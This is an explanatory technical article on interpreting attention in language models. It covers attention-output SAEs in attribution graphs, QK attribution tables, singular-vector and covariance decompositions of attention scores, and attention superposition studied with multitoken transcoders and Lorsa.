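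In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tried adding nodes for attention by training SAEs on attention outputs and combining them with CLTs. An attention feature belongs to one layer and is active at a particular token, so an edge into it covers only what that layer's heads brought to that token. In the example, the graph without attention features has a single edge of 2.5 from "Maria" to the MLP feature. Adding attention features shows that 2.0 of this passed through one attention feature at "because". The reader can also look up other texts on which that feature is active.

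The team found the addition "moderately useful" for making graphs easier to interpret, but less so than they had expected. Attention features often resembled features already in the CLT graph, or were easy to guess from them. In the example, anyone who sees an edge from "Maria" to "a pronoun for a woman comes next" can guess that attention passed on the fact that a woman's name had appeared, so a feature with that label adds little information.

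This verdict is informal. Jermyn and colleagues ask readers to treat their results like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting, and they don't say how often a guess was right. The verdict also concerns how easy the graphs are to understand. A researcher can't tell from the CLT graph which layer moved the information, or to which token, even if the content is easy to guess. The attention features are most useful for that narrower question.

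Adding attention features makes the graph more detailed, but it can also reduce the share of the prediction that the graph explains. In a CLT graph, attention with fixed patterns is exact and needs no error nodes, whereas an SAE on the attention output introduces them. In the example, removing the attention SAE would turn the attention error's 0.6 into a contribution from "Maria", and the share explained would rise from 75 to 90 per cent.

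One remedy is to give error nodes incoming edges, as Marks and colleagues do. Their circuits can then show where the content of an error came from, even though nobody can label it. Ge and colleagues, like users of CLT graphs, give error nodes no incoming edges, so tracing ends there.

Jermyn and colleagues also developed a version in which attention features can span several layers, as CLT features do. It reconstructed the vectors better than plain attention SAEs did with the same number of active features, and it made the graphs somewhat simpler.

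### Joint graphs in newer models

Most newer tools began with MLPs alone. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, open-source software that builds transcoder graphs for models of up to 14 billion parameters. They warn that these graphs often miss features that matter for attention, because the edges are computed with the attention patterns held fixed. A graph may also miss important mechanisms, they warn, if much of its influence starts at error nodes.

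Recent scores suggest that this is common. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four CLT designs on Qwen3-8B-Base, using 100 prompts whose next word was not trivial to predict. In the best design, features supplied about 90 per cent of a typical node's input (a completeness score of 0.902), but about 38 per cent of the influence on the prediction began at errors (a replacement score of 0.617). Small errors add up along a path, as in the worked example. These graphs have no errors from attention, so a graph with attention SAEs of similar quality would probably score lower.

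The same comparison shows that a design can have a higher replacement score despite a worse reconstruction. JumpReLU left 32 per cent of the variance unexplained and TopK 28 per cent, yet JumpReLU scored slightly higher, 0.589 against 0.577. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to JumpReLU having more active features, 452 per token against 360, which gives influence more routes that avoid the reconstruction errors. Scores from different projects are hard to compare unless the numbers of active features are similar.

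The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has built "complete replacement models", which replace both parts of every layer. Transcoders replace the MLPs, and Lorsa, the sparse attention units of He and colleagues, replace the attention layers. The Qwen3-1.7B graphs on Neuronpedia mark the two kinds of unit with different symbols, so a user can see whether attention or an MLP was responsible for each step. An attention SAE only describes what the original heads produced, whereas a Lorsa unit must also reproduce how they moved the information. The graph can therefore show more of the mechanism, but the replacement can also be wrong in more ways.

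Another approach changes the model instead of adding dictionaries. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further to make its attention patterns sparse, then built CLT graphs for the original and sparse versions. Over ten graphs, the sparse model needed on average 16.1 times fewer pairs of attending and attended tokens, and 3.4 times fewer heads, to account for 90 per cent of the attribution along each edge. Each edge therefore combines far fewer routes. However, the simpler graphs explain the retrained model, which may divide work between heads differently from the original.

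### What one prompt leaves open

Every graph that includes error terms as nodes reproduces the model's output exactly on the prompt it describes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this doesn't carry over to other texts, because the error terms are specific to the input. The exact match follows from how researchers build the graph, so it isn't evidence that the explanation is general.

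Ge and colleagues found that their IOI circuits use the same heads but different features when the first two names are swapped. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", the token "Mary" activates a feature for the second of two people or things joined by "and", which the model later uses to find the answer. With the names swapped, "Mary" comes before "and", and the circuit instead relies on a feature for a person or object likely to be the main topic. A researcher with a graph for just one of these prompts could wrongly assume that the model always uses the same features.

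Averaging over many prompts gives a more general circuit. Marks and colleagues did this for each type of sentence, and found that the circuits for relative clauses and for prepositional phrases, such as "The secretaries near the cars", shared more than 85 per cent of their features. But averaging can also merge separate mechanisms. In a group of texts that continue numbered lists, they found attention features that predict the next item for many numbers and letters, and narrower ones that respond only when a particular number, such as "3", occurs in a repeated pattern. The averaged circuit contains both kinds but doesn't show which the model's prediction on a given text depends on.

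Prompts that lack the behaviour provide another check. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, built a linear graph of heads and MLPs without SAEs by holding attention weights and neuron activations fixed. On IOI prompts, first-layer components received a lot of credit. They received almost as much on matched control prompts without the IOI task, so they probably act like a constant. By contrast, heads in layers 2 to 6 that earlier experiments had linked to the task appeared among the main contributors 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the controls. The same comparison would help with features. If the attention feature in the "Maria" graph contributed equally to "she" after "The choir sings because", a large contribution would be little evidence about the role of the name.

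Some edges should carry over to other prompts better than others. Like an edge between two transcoder features, the edge from an attention feature to an MLP feature at the same token has a factor, $d_m \cdot w_j$, that is the same for every text. The edge from "Maria" to the attention feature has no such constant factor, because it includes the attention weights $A^h_{ts}$. The heads may attend to different tokens on another prompt, and a graph built with fixed attention patterns doesn't show when this will happen.

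## Do these features explain why a head attends where it does?

These features mostly don't explain why a head attends where it does. An attention-output feature describes what information a layer brought to a token. DFA can trace the feature to heads and source tokens, but it takes the attention pattern as given. The SAE receives a head's output after the softmax has set the attention weights. Jermyn and colleagues report that features of this kind do not help to explain how attention patterns form.

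Tracing an attention feature to a source token with DFA doesn't explain why the head attended to that token. For example, a multiple-choice prompt might ask in what year World War II ended and offer (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Suppose a feature for "the answer is B" is active at the last token and DFA traces it to option B. If the model had wrongly attended to option A, a feature for "the answer is A" would have been active, and DFA would have traced it just as clearly to option A. The model decides by attending to one option and not the others, and DFA only traces what happens after that decision.

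Features can still help explain the patterns of later heads, whose queries and keys are computed from the residual stream. If the stream at option B contains a "correct answer" feature, a later head may attend there because of it.

### An attention score as a table of feature pairs

Before the softmax, the score of head $h$ for query position $i$ and key position $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{\top} M x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad M = W_Q^{\top} W_K$$

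Suppose an SAE writes the stream at each position as a sum of features plus a remainder $r$, which contains the decoder bias and the reconstruction error. With $f_m$ for the feature activations at the query position and $g_n$ for those at the key position, multiplying out gives

$$\sqrt{d_h}\; s_{ij} = \sum_{m,n} f_m\, g_n\, (d_m^{\top} M d_n) + \sum_m f_m\, (d_m^{\top} M r_j) + \sum_n g_n\, (r_i^{\top} M d_n) + r_i^{\top} M r_j$$

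The terms of the first sum form a table with one entry for each pair of a query feature and a key feature. The factor $d_m^{\top} M d_n$ depends only on the weights. An entry is large only if both features are active and the head's weights connect them. In DFA, by contrast, a source feature's contribution depends on one activation. With 50 active features at each position, the table has 2,500 entries.

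The expansion works for any way of writing the stream as a sum, so one could use the features of all earlier attention-output and MLP-output SAEs instead of a single SAE on the stream. The errors of those SAEs would add up, however.

In a made-up version of the World War II example, the features "a multiple-choice answer comes next" and "the question asks for a year" have activations of 2 and 1 at the last token. At option B, the features "correct answer" and "a year" have activations of 3 and 2. The table shows the product of each pair of activations and the head's weight for that pair, which includes the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$.

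| Query feature | Key feature "correct answer" (3) | Key feature "a year" (2) |
|---|---|---|
| "A multiple-choice answer comes next" (2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 |
| "The question asks for a year" (1) | 1 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 | 1 × 2 × 2.0 = 4.0 |

The score for option B is 7.7, and more than half of it comes from the two features about years.

### A high score is not yet attention

Options A and C are also years, but their "correct answer" feature is inactive, so each has a score of 0.4 + 4.0 = 4.4. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, and the pair of year features adds 4.0 to all three options, so removing that pair doesn't change how the head divides its attention among them. The table shows this, along with the result when the text also contains 20 other tokens that score zero.

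| Pairs included | Score of B | Score of A and of C | Attention on B, options only | Attention on B, with 20 other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7.7 | 4.4 | 93% | 92% |
| Without the two year features | 3.7 | 0.4 | 93% | 64% |
| Without "multiple-choice" and "correct answer" | 4.7 | 4.4 | 40% | 38% |

The largest entry in the score table therefore explains why the head attends to the options and not to the rest of the text, but it says nothing about why B wins. For that, the smaller entry of 3.0 is the one that matters. For small changes there is a general formula. If a pair contributes $c_k$ to the score at each position $k$, its effect on the attention weight at $j$ is approximately

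$$\Delta A_{ij} \approx A_{ij}\Big(c_j - \sum_k A_{ik}\, c_k\Big)$$

A pair raises attention to a token only if it contributes more there than it does on average over the positions the head attends to.

If normalisation and position encoding leave it unchanged, a constant on the key side, such as a key bias, adds the same amount to every position's score and cancels in the softmax. A constant on the query side can still affect attention, because it multiplies key features that vary from token to token. For example, it can make the head attend more to names, whatever the current word is.

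### Normalisation, position and error

Like recursive DFA, the expansion has to hold the normalisation scale at each position fixed. The query's scale multiplies every score in the row by the same factor, which makes the pattern sharper or flatter, while each key's scale affects only that key's score.

Many current models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. The factor for a feature pair then depends on the distance between the tokens:

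$$d_m^{\top} W_Q^{\top} R_{j-i}\, W_K\, d_n$$

Here $R_{j-i}$ is the rotation for that distance. If a pair of feature vectors lies in one rotating plane and contributes 3.0 when the vectors point the same way, it contributes 1.5 after a rotation of 60 degrees and nothing after 90. A table for one pair of tokens may therefore not hold when the same two features are further apart.

Reconstruction errors also do more harm here than in DFA because they affect both the query and the key. If features supply 80 per cent of what the head reads at the query and 80 per cent at the key, pairs of features explain only 64 per cent of the score.

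### QK attributions in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic call this expansion "QK attributions" and published the most detailed study of it in July 2025. They start from an attribution graph and use the head loadings described earlier to find which heads carry an edge between two tokens. For each of those heads, they list the terms of the score by size and describe the feature on each side.

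To assign an edge to individual heads, they had to rule out routes that pass through heads in several layers. Adding attention-output SAEs to a transcoder graph rules out these routes, but when they tried it, errors accumulated across layers until error nodes dominated the attributions. They settled on residual-stream SAEs at every layer, although effects through MLPs are then no longer linear.

Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". An earlier graph had shown a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output, but not why the model attended to that token. The QK attributions suggest that the heads attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, the researchers scaled down the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where the chosen heads compute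 their attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and instead predicted generic names for aunts. Because the information available for copying was unchanged, this is good evidence that the features affect where the heads attend.

They also asked how "Sally" came to carry the information that it was an aunt's name. Heads at "Sally" attend to "Aunt" mainly because a "first name" feature in the query matches a "title before a name" feature in the key. If the text contained several names with titles, the heads would also need to favour the nearest title, but the study does not settle what role position plays.

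A longer name, "Aunt Mary Sue", shows why one label per head can be too simple. At the second "Mary", one feature pair matches "Mary" with "the token after Mary", and another matches two features for names of aunts and uncles. The cross terms between them are weak, so the two pairs add to the attention score almost independently. Other pairs also contribute, including a query bias that favours names.

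### The multiple-choice decision

Using the World War II question, Kamath and colleagues found that the relevant heads tend to attend to correct answers in any text, because the query bias interacts with "correct answer" features. The tendency is stronger when query features indicate that a multiple-choice answer is expected. They tested this by lowering the "correct answer" features on option B and raising them on A or C, and they report that the model's answers support the mechanism.

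This leaves open how the model knows that 1945 is correct. The graph suggests that the "correct answer" features combine features for 1945 as the end of the war with features for the question. The researchers could not trace this further because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

Their most surprising case asks for a yes or no on whether a banana is yellow. They had expected the model to work out the colour first and then compare it with the colour in the question. They found no clear evidence of this. Instead, two groups of heads compare the colour in the query directly with "banana" in the key:

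| | Banana with yellow | Banana with red |
|---|---|---|
| "Concordance" heads | Raises the score | Lowers the score |
| "Discordance" heads | Lowers the score | Raises the score |

In the version with "yellow", the researchers turned down a "yellow" feature in the query and turned up a "red" one. Attention from the colour to "banana" fell in the concordance heads and rose in the discordance heads, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", apparently through a query feature for numbers five apart. DFA with fixed attention patterns would have missed the cause in all these cases, because the inputs from "banana" looked much the same for right and wrong colours, although different heads carried them.

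These are case studies on prompts the researchers chose, so they don't show how often the method succeeds. Kamath and colleagues also note that the method explains attention scores but not how positions compete for attention. Tables for the rival tokens are available, but a person has to search them for the feature pairs that kept attention away from those tokens.

### Looking for a shorter list

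A table of thousands of pairs would be easier to read if each query feature interacted with only one key feature. Jermyn and colleagues tried to learn such a list with a method they call QK diagonalisation. Two encoders turn a head's query and key vectors into features, and only features with the same number interact:

$$\hat{s}_{ij} = \sum_m a_m(q_i)\, b_m(k_j)$$

Training pushes the softmax of these scores towards the head's real attention pattern and penalises the number of active features. Unlike an attention-output SAE, this method is trained to reproduce the pattern.

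The results were mixed. When each side of a pair was a single direction, the researchers struggled to get the normalised error down to about 0.25 while keeping the number of active features well below the head's dimension. About a thousand induction features made nearly all of the contribution, however many features the researchers allowed. Many of these were readable and more specific than simple token matching, including one for repeated surnames and one for syllables that start with C or K. The other features contributed almost nothing, and they tended to cancel each other out when the researchers trained on all the heads of a layer together. The researchers suspect that a reasonable number of such simple pairs can't reproduce real attention patterns, and they turned to pairs in which each side has several dimensions.

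### Covariances between matching queries and keys

SAE features are not the only way to divide a score. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a property that the researcher already has in mind. They collect query vectors with keys that match them on the property and keys that don't, holding everything else constant. They then subtract the average products:

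$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q k^{\top} \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[q k^{\top} \mid \text{no match}]$$

Suppose the first coordinate of a head's space encodes a word's category and the second encodes that it is a noun. If the average query-key products in these coordinates are 4 and 3 for matching keys and −1 and 3 for the others, the differences are 5 and 0. The noun coordinate cancels because it doesn't distinguish the keys, just as a score shared by all positions cancels in the softmax. The singular vectors of $\Delta C$ give the directions that carry the property in the queries and in the keys.

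The researchers first trained single heads on an artificial task with two known hidden properties. The method recovered how many dimensions each property had as long as the head had room for both. When it didn't, the head stored them in superposition and the estimates became unreliable.

Some heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct pick out items of a requested category from a list. For these heads, the method needed only one direction for each of five categories, such as fruits or animals. Swapping the key coordinates of a fruit and an animal in the space spanned by these five directions moved much of the attention from one to the other, far more than swapping coordinates in a random space of the same dimension. Some attention did not move, so the heads must also use other information.

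They also studied prompts that put nine objects into labelled boxes and ask which box holds the jam. A model can find the box by the object's place in the list or by the word "jam" itself. The object's place in the list took up two or three dimensions, and its identity took up nine or ten. Exchanging either part moved some of the attention to another box, and exchanging both moved most of it. In one example, splitting the scores between the two parts showed that each part gave some support to a wrong box, which was not visible in the final pattern.

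Ge and colleagues, like Kamath and colleagues, needed SAE features to break down such interactions. This method needs no trained dictionary, but it finds only properties that someone thought to test. For example, a researcher who did not suspect that heads compare answers for correctness could not have set up the matching pairs.

### The head's own singular vectors

The matrix $M$ has a decomposition that needs neither a dictionary nor a hypothesis. Its singular value decomposition gives pairs of a query direction $u_k$ and a key direction $v_k$, each pair with a strength $\sigma_k$, and the score becomes

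$$\sqrt{d_h}\; s_{ij} = \sum_{k} \sigma_k\, (x_i \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

Each query direction interacts with exactly one key direction, which is the structure QK diagonalisation was meant to learn. A head in GPT-2 Small has only 64 such pairs. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, found that on IOI prompts, 20 or fewer of these pairs typically account for a head's score, and often just two or three do.

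That count depends on how they separate signal from noise. They discard the largest set of terms that adds up to zero or less. If the terms are 5, 2, 1 and −3, the last three add up to zero, so only the 5 remains. But a discarded term can still matter, since removing only the 2 would lower the score from 5 to 3.

A short list is also useful only if the directions mean something. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, asked why the directions should correspond to features. They trained a toy model to store 20 features in ten dimensions, with a head that had to attend whenever one particular feature was in the query and another in the key. The head's matrix had a single large singular value after training, and the two corresponding singular vectors matched the two features. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs to detect,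 all 20 pairs matched singular vectors.

They also proved a version of this result. If the head has to detect one pair of features, $a$ in the query and $b$ in the key, then after training

$$u_1 \propto \Sigma_X^{-1} a, \qquad v_1 \propto \Sigma_Y^{-1} b$$

where $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ describe how the features in the queries and in the keys are spread over the available directions. If they are spread evenly, the singular vectors point exactly along $a$ and $b$. If not, they tilt away from crowded directions. When the researchers made the spread about as uneven as it is in GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors was still above 0.75.

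The evidence from real models is indirect because their true features are unknown. If the alignment holds, a few singular vectors should account for a head's preference for one token over the others. In Pythia-160M, one to four were typically enough for heads involved in IOI, and the number fell during training. Randomly rotating the singular vectors while keeping the singular values removed this sparsity, so a few large singular values alone don't explain it.

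The match may not always be this good. Singular vectors are at right angles to each other, and a head has no more of them than it has dimensions. Superposition allows many more features, which overlap. In the toy model, when there were too many features for the head, the less important ones shared singular vectors. The decomposition is also ambiguous when two singular values are equal, because any rotation of the two directions fits equally well.

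Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, avoid the limit on the number of directions. They split each weight matrix into many simple parts, possibly more than it has rows or columns, and train them so that removing any of the parts a given text doesn't need preserves the model's output. Attention scores come from pairs of query parts and key parts. For example, one query part is active on some forms of "to be", and it combines with a particular key part to detect "it" followed by such a verb. So far they have applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters.

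### What would have to go for the attention to move?

A list of contributions to a score doesn't show which ones the head needed. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) searched for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest space they write to, such that the head would not have attended to the token without those contributions. They replaced the softmax with a simpler measure, a token's score minus the average score of the others.

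Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, refined the search in a method called ACC++:

1. Choose a head and a pair of tokens on which it places a lot of attention.
2. Split the residual stream at one of the tokens into the outputs of all earlier components.
3. Project each output onto each of the head's singular vectors, so that every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate.
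4. Rank the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight.
5. Remove them in that order, recomputing the softmax each time, until the weight falls below a threshold.

In the World War II example, removing the two year features would not change how the head chooses among the options, so a search that recomputes the softmax would not count them as causes of that choice. On IOI prompts, including the softmax shrank the average circuit from 688 components to 87 in Gemma 2 2B and from 205 to 85 in GPT-2 Small. The procedure doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set, because it removes one candidate at a time and stops at a threshold that the researchers choose by a rule of thumb.

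A language model described each contribution from texts where it was strong. The contribution counted as interpretable if the description fitted those texts better than random ones. By this fairly lenient test, 63 per cent of the contributions were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma 2 2B.

The IOI results agree with what Ge and colleagues had found with SAEs, though the two methods make different assumptions. In both sets of results, the heads stay the same while the information that directs them changes. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two groups according to which name came first. On "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item of a pair. Head 8.6 writes the matching signal at "to", and name mover 9.9 then attends to "Kelly". When the correct name comes first, the same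 name mover relies on other signals, which the automatic descriptions link to parallel or repeated structures. In Pythia-160M, the circuits instead group by the wording of the prompt.

ACC++ stops at MLPs, as recursive DFA does, so it can't show why an MLP wrote a signal that attracted attention.

### Which features can direct attention?

All these studies begin with texts or with a particular head. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) instead used the weights to study which SAE features could influence attention in the next layer. For each feature in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, they passed the decoder direction through every head's query and key matrices to get a score for each possible feature pair. This score is the same weight-only factor as in the expansion above. They then applied a softmax over all key features, treating each as a separate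 token.

They call a feature a query specialist if its ten best-matching key features receive more than 95 per cent of this simulated attention in at least one head. A key hub is a feature that receives, on average, more than 25 per cent of the simulated attention from each of the ten query features that attend to it most. Both kinds occur at every depth. In the Gemma models, their number rises and falls every two layers, as the layers alternate between attending only to nearby tokens and attending to the whole text.

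Real tokens have many active features at once, so the model would never produce the simulated pattern. Liu and Deng therefore removed features on texts where they were active and measured the change in the head's real attention. They compared each feature with an ordinary one of similar length that was active at the same token. The median effect was at least 43 times as large for query specialists and at least 9 times as large for key hubs. The weights predict quite well which features influence attention, though not which token will receive the most attention in a given text.

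A feature's role in attention can also differ from what its label suggests. In the Gemma models, features tied to a clear group of words generally took part less in the next layer's attention than other features, so a researcher who reads only the features that are easy to label could miss many of those that influence where the heads attend. But in the early layers of Llama, features that recognise particular input words could take part more than other features.

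The same calculation would work for MLP-output features and for attention features multiplied by $W_O$. It would show which later heads each part of a layer can redirect.

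## Does an attention feature belong to one head or one layer?

Attention features differ in how many heads write them. The "board" feature depends almost entirely on one head, while the "Dave" feature in GPT-2 Small is spread over several. Features spread over several heads may come from attention superposition, a hypothesised effect in which a layer performs more units of attention behaviour than it has heads, by spreading one unit over several heads and using one head for several units. If so, attributing such a feature to one head could be misleading, because no single head performs the whole unit.

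### Why a model might share heads

Jermyn, Olah and Henighan introduced the idea in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), using rules called skip-trigrams, which predict a third word from the current word and one that appeared earlier. For example, after an earlier "keep", the word "in" should lead to "mind", "at" to "bay" and "under" to "wraps". The current word affects how strongly a head attends to "keep", but not what the head copies from it. A single head would therefore raise the predictions for "mind", "bay" and "wraps" in the same proportions in all three cases.

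Two heads can handle all three rules. Suppose that when they attend to "keep", head 1 adds 3 to the score of "mind", 2 to "bay" and 0 to "wraps", and head 2 adds 0, 2 and 3 to the same words.

| Current word | Heads attending to "keep" | "mind" | "bay" | "wraps" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "in" | Head 1 | **3** | 2 | 0 |
| "at" | Both | 3 | **4** | 3 |
| "under" | Head 2 | 0 | 2 | **3** |

The correct word has the highest score in every row. But head 1 on its own favours "mind" after "at", so someone who studied only that head might conclude that it makes mistakes.

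The researchers trained one-layer transformers on random tokens in which some rules of this kind occurred unusually often. When there were more conflicting rules than heads, the models spread the rules over several heads. The researchers therefore advised caution about studying one head in isolation.

### Five units in two heads

Jermyn, Olah and Conerly used a simpler model in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). They generated five attention units, each with its own attention pattern $A^k$ and OV matrix $W^k$, both consisting mostly of zeros. The correct output was the sum of what the five units produce from a random input $X$, followed by a ReLU. The model had to approximate this with two heads. It learned ten mixing weights $u_{hk}$ and used the same weights to build each head's pattern and its OV matrix:

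$$\hat{A}^h = \sum_k u_{hk} A^k, \qquad \hat{W}^h = \sum_k u_{hk} W^k$$

Let $u_k$ be the pair of weights that places unit $k$ in the two heads. Before the ReLU, the model's output is then

$$\sum_h \hat{A}^h X \hat{W}^h = \sum_k \lVert u_k \rVert^2 A^k X W^k + \sum_{k \neq l} (u_k \cdot u_l)\, A^k X W^l$$

The terms of the first sum are the correct outputs when each $u_k$ has length 1. The terms of the second sum are errors, in which one unit's OV matrix determines what is copied and another unit's pattern determines where it goes. The errors would vanish if all the $u_k$ were at right angles to each other, but only two can be in two dimensions. If the five pairs pointed in evenly spaced directions around a circle, neighbours would have a dot product of 0.31 and the others −0.81. The ReLU would remove many of the negative errors.

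When the researchers plotted the five pairs, the arrangement strongly resembled those that Elhage, Hume and colleagues had found for features in superposition. Superposition tended to disappear when the OV matrices were dense. The formula suggests a reason. When the patterns and OV matrices are both sparse, most entries of the error terms are zero, so sharing a head adds little error.

This model is given the correct attention patterns and can add or subtract them freely, whereas a real head has to compute a single pattern with a softmax. The experiment therefore shows that sharing heads can help, but not that language models share them.

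Results from toy models that compute their own attention are also hard to interpret. A reader of *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, a follow-up to the 2023 experiments, objected that a one-layer attention model is not a set of skip-trigrams. What looks like skip-trigrams in superposition may be a different algorithm that the researchers haven't recognised. A co-author largely agreed and was less impressed with the work in retrospect, but still found some of the behaviours interesting.

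### Several roles without superposition

Most heads in GPT-2 Small appear to have several roles, but this doesn't show that they share those roles with other heads. Luger and colleagues explain that a neuron writes only one direction, so later layers need other neurons to tell its meanings apart, whereas a head in GPT-2 Small can write in 64 dimensions. The head can therefore use separate directions for separate roles, and later layers can distinguish them without relying on another head.

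Luger and colleagues found a clear example of a head with several roles in an early layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The tokenizer splits "1776" into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second piece to the first. It also attends from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and from one line break to the previous one. The head's queries, keys and outputs form a separate cluster for each behaviour. They haven't determined whether other heads share these behaviours.

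The opposite mistake is also possible, because a head may respond to many different features and still have one role. The same team examined a head that selects the correct option in multiple-choice questions. On other texts, it responds to features for sentiment labels or for speakers in a dialogue. These features are nearly at right angles in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close together. The team's best guess is that the head has one general role, finding content the model has marked as relevant.

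To demonstrate attention superposition, researchers therefore have to show that one unit depends on several heads. They have looked for this by replacing attention with sparse units and checking how those units relate to the original heads.

### How a multitoken transcoder works

Jermyn and colleagues developed the multitoken transcoder, which learns what information a feature carries together with the route it takes. It reads the residual stream entering a layer and predicts the attention output in three steps:

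1. At every source token $j$, an encoder like an SAE's calculates the feature's activation $s_m(j)$.
2. The feature moves to later tokens along its own mix of the layer's attention patterns, with a fixed weight $\lambda_{mh}$ for each head.
3. At the destination, the decoder writes the feature's direction $d_m$.

With $b$ for a constant, the predicted output at token $i$ is

$$b + \sum_m d_m \sum_{j \le i} \Big(\lambda_{m0}\, I_{ij} + \sum_h \lambda_{mh} A^h_{ij}\Big)\, s_m(j)$$

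The term $I_{ij}$ is 1 when $i = j$ and 0 otherwise, so a feature can also stay at its own token. This lets the transcoder imitate an MLP if researchers train it to predict the whole layer.

Suppose a feature for women's names has an activation of 2 at "Maria" in "Maria sings because", with weights of 1 for head 1 and 0.5 for head 2. As in the earlier example, the attention from "because" to "Maria" is 0.5 in head 1 and 0.6 in head 2. The amount that arrives at "because" is 2 × (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 1.6, with 1.0 from head 1 and 0.6 from head 2.

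Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many features had clear attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s. Another tracked negative sentiment that was about to be negated, and its output changed sign after the negation.

An alternative is to take ordinary SAE features and then find which heads move them. To test this, the researchers trained an encoder only to reconstruct the residual stream at each token, then learned a single head to move each feature. This performed somewhat better than a single-head transcoder when few features were active, but similarly or worse otherwise, and the features were much harder to interpret. This suggests that what attention moves is linked to where it moves it, so a method should learn the two together.

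### What happens when each feature gets one head

To test for attention superposition, Jermyn and colleagues trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. It usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Its features also looked worse and more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated.

If one unit used two heads, a single-head transcoder would need at least two features to represent it, so the result fits the hypothesis. But mixing patterns can also help when every unit belongs to one head. Suppose head 1 divides its attention equally between a name and a verb because it has two roles, while head 2 attends only to the verb. Subtracting half of head 2's pattern from head 1's leaves attention only on the name. A transcoder feature could use this difference to isolate the name, even though only head 1 copies names. The advantage of mixing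 may come partly from separating the roles within each head.

Some features seem to belong to particular heads. The transcoder's induction features relied mainly on known induction heads, and often several of them had nearly identical head weights. Grouping features by these weights revealed other meaningful groups, including one for a token's place in its sentence and one for induction in code. Features in the same group rely on similar combinations of heads but carry different information.

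Each feature may be only part of a larger unit. A transcoder feature can write in only one direction, so a head that copies any word must appear as many features, one for each kind of content. Luger and colleagues think such behaviours might be better understood as single units that write in many dimensions. The 450 induction features tied mostly to head 1.6 in GELU-2L could be parts of one such unit.

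The group sizes followed a smooth power law, with no sign of separate classes. Jermyn and colleagues had expected that features might fall into two classes, narrow rules that carry one direction and broad copying that carries many.

### Replacing the layer with sparse heads

Lorsa (Low-Rank Sparse Attention), the set of sparse units by He and colleagues, gives up the original patterns and learns new ones. With $A^u$ for a unit's attention pattern, $w^u$ for the one direction it reads and $o^u$ for the one it writes, its activation at token $i$ is

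$$z_i^u = \sum_{j \le i} A^u_{ij}\,(w^u \cdot x_j)$$

The output is the sum of $z_i^u\, o^u$ over the $K$ units with the largest activations. Training fits this sum to the original attention output. In each layer of Pythia-160M, about 6,000 units replace the 12 heads, and 64 are active on each token. In each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, about 32,000 units replace the 32 heads, and 128 are active on each token.

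Despite these numbers, the units are not fully independent, because groups of 64 in Pythia and 128 in Llama share one set of query and key weights. Pythia's roughly 6,000 units therefore have only 96 different attention patterns per layer. He and colleagues shared the weights to keep the model practical, since performance fell sharply when they gave the queries and keys fewer dimensions than in the original heads. Each group is almost a normal head with most of its output dimensions switched off at any time.

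He and colleagues also fixed the query and key weights to those of the original heads, so that each unit had to use one original head's pattern. Unexplained variance rose from 11.3 to 12.4 per cent. The learned patterns therefore capture something that the original patterns don't, but the difference is modest. The two- to fourfold difference for transcoders isn't directly comparable, because it measures how many active features are needed to reach the same error.

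Jermyn and colleagues had earlier tried a similar replacement layer, with a penalty that favours simple units. Some units implemented single skip-trigrams and others seemed to perform induction, but the results were messy. The researchers think the training setup was probably the cause.

### How many heads does a Lorsa unit combine?

He and colleagues estimated how much each original head in Pythia-160M contributes to each unit, then counted the heads needed to account for more than 90 per cent of that unit.

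| Original heads needed | Share of Lorsa units |
|---|---|
| One | About a half |
| Two | About a quarter |
| Three | About an eighth |
| More than three | About an eighth |

The paper's main text says that about 25 per cent of units are spread over several heads. That matches the share needing three or more heads, but including units that need two raises it to about half. The count also depends on the cutoff, which classes a unit as needing two heads even when one supplies 88 per cent of its output and the other 12 per cent.

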